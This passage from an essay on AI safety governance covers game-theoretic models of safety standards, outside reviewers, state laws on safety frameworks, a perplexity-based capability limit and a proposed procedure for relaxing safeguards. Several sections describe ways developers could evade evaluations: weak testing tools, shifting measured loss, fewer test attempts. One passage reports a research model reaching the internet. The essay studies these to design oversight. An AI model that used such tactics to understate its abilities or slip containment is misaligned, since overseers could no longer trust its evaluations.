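| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
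| 0.6 | None | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A strict standard on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer then leaves so much of the work to the specialist that the specialist barely breaks even. With standards on both companies, safety reaches the same level and both earn more than they did without regulation. Unregulated, both do too little because each pays the whole cost of its own contribution but receives only half the revenue from it. Neither wants to do more unless the other does too, and the two standards commit both to doing more.

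The full version adds performance, which also brings in revenue. In one numerical example with three specialists, a standard for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a standard for the developer avoided this and raised safety without reducing performance. Performance can also rise, for instance if safety work makes a system cheaper to improve in other ways.

The developer in this model does less because someone else has to do more, even if it doesn't think any rule is overcautious. Trammell calls this crowding out. A regulator should therefore be wary when a developer asks to relax a safeguard because its customers must test the product anyway.

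Laufer and colleagues find that a weak standard on specialists can backfire whenever the developer would have paid for some safety without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit. The first condition may fail for the worst dangers. Few customers will pay more for a chatbot because it refuses to help with biological weapons, so a developer might spend little on such refusals unless a rule required it. If it would have spent nothing, a weak standard can't reduce its contribution. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly and enforce its standards, which no AI regulator can yet do.

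### Voluntary commitments between rivals

Rivals affect each other differently, because neither builds on the other's work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing for a prize. A company that takes precautions pays for them and advances one step per round. A company that skips them pays nothing and advances *s* steps per round, but if it wins or ties, it loses everything with probability *p*.

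Two companies that both skip precautions finish *s* times as fast and keep the prize with probability 1 − *p*. They do better than two careful companies if *s*(1 − *p*) is above 1, which means

*p* < 1 − 1/*s*

What companies actually do is another matter. Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it skips precautions, it wins outright against a careful rival and ties with a careless one, so on average it expects three-quarters of the prize, multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). If it is careful, it ties with a careful rival and loses to a careless one, for an average of one-quarter. Carelessness therefore pays until

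*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* at 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both companies do better by skipping precautions. Between 33% and 78%, companies that copy their more successful rivals end up careless, even though both would gain from being careful. Above 78%, they end up careful. The race experiment described earlier used the same speeds and tested one level of risk in each range.

Penalizing every skipped precaution helps in the middle range of risk, but in the lowest range it slows work that benefits both companies, a problem Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Regulators seldom know the risk of a new technology until people are already using it, so it is hard to limit penalties to cases where the risk is high enough.

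Han and colleagues propose letting companies choose, before the race, whether to commit to taking precautions in every round. The agreement holds only if both companies accept, and a rival or an institution can slow down a company that breaks it. A company that declines can skip precautions without penalty. In simulations, this avoided over-regulation at low risk and made development safer at intermediate risk than punishment alone did.

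The result depends on the sanction, because without one a company could promise to be careful and then overtake any rival that believed the promise. Anthropic's pledge to pause carried no sanction, and the company could drop it by rewriting its own policy.

The advice also depends on whom an accident harms. In the model, an accident harms only the careless company, and "social welfare" means the welfare of the racing companies. If each accident also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, skipping precautions would be worthwhile only when the risk was below about 3%, rather than 33%. For a danger such as a pandemic, there would be almost no level of risk at which companies should be free to decline precautions.

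Laufer and colleagues favour compulsory standards and Han and colleagues voluntary ones largely because they assume different things. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two companies contribute to one product, safety brings in revenue, and both foresee how the other will respond. In Han and colleagues' model, the companies are rivals, safety only takes money and time, and they learn by copying whoever does well. But companies in both models gain from a promise that they can't break without a significant loss. The two companies in the last row of the table would sign a contract for those contributions if a court could enforce it. The papers mainly disagree over whether a company may refuse to promise anything, which should depend on how much of the harm would fall on other people.

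### Outside reviewers and internal gates

Anthropic has moved some authority away from its managers. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. This power adds to the outside review that Anthropic's policy already required in some circumstances. The trust must also approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, which makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient one. Reviewers can criticise a report, but they can't block a change to a threshold.

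*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the staged safety procedure that OpenAI published on November 18, 2026. The safety reviews before staff use and before release must cover both the model and its safeguards. Staff use already increases exposure greatly, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's own source code.

Reviewing the safeguards along with the model is useful because the main protection changes from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating the model. Once staff use it, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour, filters and monitoring. A team could therefore move a model to a stage where the strongest safeguard no longer applied and still truthfully report that it had not weakened any safeguard.

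Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the final decision stays inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. If the committee can and will use that power, it is a real check, because its duty is to OpenAI's mission and not to shareholders.

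Outsiders have begun to work inside OpenAI as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

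Assessors' access matters because the easiest ways to use up a safety margin don't show up in a finished report. An assessor would have to see the test runs, not just the final score of 58, to tell that the team used weak tools. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have, and to let them verify its safety practices and report incidents.

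*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing in September an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would instead require developers to let in outside evaluators.

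Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone must also be able to make the company fix those problems, which is Hedlund's condition of control. A developer that can release a model despite a critical review has kept nearly all its freedom. The stockbrokers' regulator can fine and expel its members, so copying its powers would matter more than copying its structure.

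### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to review their frameworks yearly and publish material changes. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days, along with the dated changelog described earlier.

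None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before lowering a margin. Under California's law, a developer could raise its alert threshold from 60 to 75 on March 1, release a model that scores 70 on March 2 and publish its reasons on March 31. Lawmakers had some reason not to require approval, since few officials could yet judge whether 60 or 75 is right. Having to justify a change still discourages the worst excuses and leaves a record for courts and journalists.

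The laws also cover the framework but not how staff apply it. The developer initially decides whether a change is material. Swapping the tools used in a test could lower every score by ten points without changing the framework's wording.

Companies can also spread their safety practices across more than one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its safety work and includes practices the law doesn't require. If only the governance framework counts as its legal framework, OpenAI might be able to weaken one of those extra practices without having to justify it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally reviews the governance framework at least once a year, and that its head of safety systems, security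 chief and general counsel are among those who can propose changes.

### A shared limit on capability

If competition makes companies use up their margins, a limit has to bind rivals too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

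Their measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so a lower figure means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

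Developers measure perplexity before a model learns to carry out tasks, so a team can't make the model look safer by giving it weak tools or few attempts, as it can in a test of dangerous abilities. Perplexity also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it a good candidate for one measure among several.

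Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which the Japanese site oaoage summarises in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Second, developers can shift the number by changing the make-up of the training or the format of the test. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

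Kaplan's figures suggest that a limit based on loss can stop a less capable model and allow a more capable one. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

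A company can fully comply with a limit on the first stage of training and still offset it by spending the money it saves on the second. It could also stay within the limit by making its measured loss look worse. OpenAI measures its loss on private computer code, so a developer near the limit could leave some code out of the first stage and teach it in the second, and the finished model might be just as capable.

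Each company also measures on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable, as The Rupture Brief notes. A loss of 0.80 at one company may correspond to 0.90 at another. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. As the proposal stands, each company would control both the measurement and its response. Kaplan suggests combining several measures and having outside evaluators check them, which would close some of these loopholes.

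OpenAI's plan to loosen the limits as safety methods improve could cancel the safety gained from those methods. In Trammell's formula, the chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is safety work and *C* is the limit on capability. If *S* is 10 and *C* is 4, the chance of survival is 67%. If safety work doubles and the limit stays at 4, survival rises to 82%. If the limit doubles as well, survival stays at 67%, so the rule itself has an offset share of 100%. Raising the limit only to 6 gives 74% and keeps about half the benefit. Those who set such limits should decide in advance how much of each safety improvement to keep as safety.

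### A procedure for relaxing a safeguard

The following procedure is an untested proposal that builds on the arrangements above. It uses the earlier example, in which evaluators believe danger begins at 80 and the alert is at 60. The training team thinks danger begins at 95 and asks to move the alert to 75.

A team that wants to relax a safeguard first has to state whether it thinks the safeguard is unnecessary, or necessary but too great a competitive disadvantage while rivals go without it. Testing the model can settle only the first claim. The second should go to a body that can hold rivals to the same safeguard. If the company still wants to relax a safeguard it considers necessary, it should have to say that it is accepting more risk.

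To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of attempts at a dangerous task would succeed with help from a model scoring 80, outside reviewers need about 60 attempts without a success. If they run only 20 and all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The team's model scores 58, so the testers would have to imitate a stronger one, for example by letting human experts fill in what the model can't do. Whether this step works depends on Hedlund's condition of control. The team still controls the limit if it chooses the testers and judges the results, but it can only argue its case if the reviewers do both. The testing takes weeks of scarce experts' time, and the testers themselves might learn something dangerous.

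Until the evidence is complete, the developer adds **replacement protection**, another safeguard against the same danger. Reviewers should compare safeguards by how much each lets through, since one that stops 80% of attacks lets through twice as many as one that stops 90%. They should also check that no other team is already counting on the new safeguard. Staff who see an impressive new filter may feel protected and take less care elsewhere, as the Oslo taxi drivers did with better brakes. Telling them what the filter misses should help. The protection may also be expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that OpenAI's 20% increase in computing costs will make it harder for new companies to enter the field.

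The alert moves to 67 for a 90-day trial, for research use only. Reviewers would learn almost nothing by waiting for an accident. If the change caused one serious incident every 1,000 days, a 90-day trial would pass without one about 91% of the time. Reviewers should run planned attacks and check whether the team has changed how it trains or tests. The team has a strong motive to behave well during the trial, since a bad result would end it, but that motive weakens afterwards. The helmet studies also leave open whether people compensate only after months. Reviewers should therefore return without notice a year later. The drawback is that the team gets less than it asked for, even if it was right.

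**Trigger for reversal.** Before the trial starts, both sides write down what will return the alert to 60. If one success in 20 planned attacks triggered the return, a model with an acceptable true attack success rate of 5% would fail 64% of the time. If the trigger were three successes, that model would fail only 7.5% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 20% would fail 79% of the time. The return should be automatic, because managers under pressure can waive a rule, as NASA's did a week before a launch. It also has to be fast. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a research model reached the internet in September, OpenAI halted the work two and a half hours after human review began, and that it has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A good trigger changes both the effect of using up the new margin and the motivation to do so, because a team that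 uses it up soon loses it. A trigger can't help with irreversible changes, such as publishing a model's weights, so those should never go through a trial.

**Publication.** Before a change takes effect, the developer publishes the request, the evidence, the replacement and the name of the person who decided. It also publishes refused requests. Outsiders can then see whether requests follow new findings or a rival's releases, and whether the developer only ever asks to loosen its rules. To correct that bias, the reviewer should also re-examine, for each request, one other safeguard that nobody has complained about. Publication makes the margin more visible, which by Hedlund's reasoning makes offsetting more likely. But the team already knows about the margin, so publication mainly informs people who can check on the team. Rivals and attackers also learn something, so the developer will have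 to withhold details that would help them.

Following this procedure can take more time than it saves. Suppose false alarms take up six weeks of the team's time a year, and a request has an even chance of success. Over two years, a request would save six weeks on average. If making it takes ten weeks of work, the team won't make one. It can run the test with fewer attempts instead, which takes no extra time. A strict procedure can therefore lead teams to evade the test quietly rather than make an honest request, just as lower speed limits mostly increased the number of drivers breaking them.

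A faster review for small, reversible changes would help. Reviewers might decide within three weeks on any change of up to five points that doesn't affect a release. They would have to add up all such changes over a year, because otherwise a team could move the alert from 60 to 75 in three five-point steps. If the reviewers miss a deadline, the request should go to a second reviewer rather than take effect by default.

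Companies will still abandon some rules, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. If a procedure allows no exceptions, a company may delete the whole rule to get one. The procedure could instead let the company suspend a rule for 90 days if the board approves and the company publishes its reason. The rule would then return automatically unless the board voted again to suspend it.
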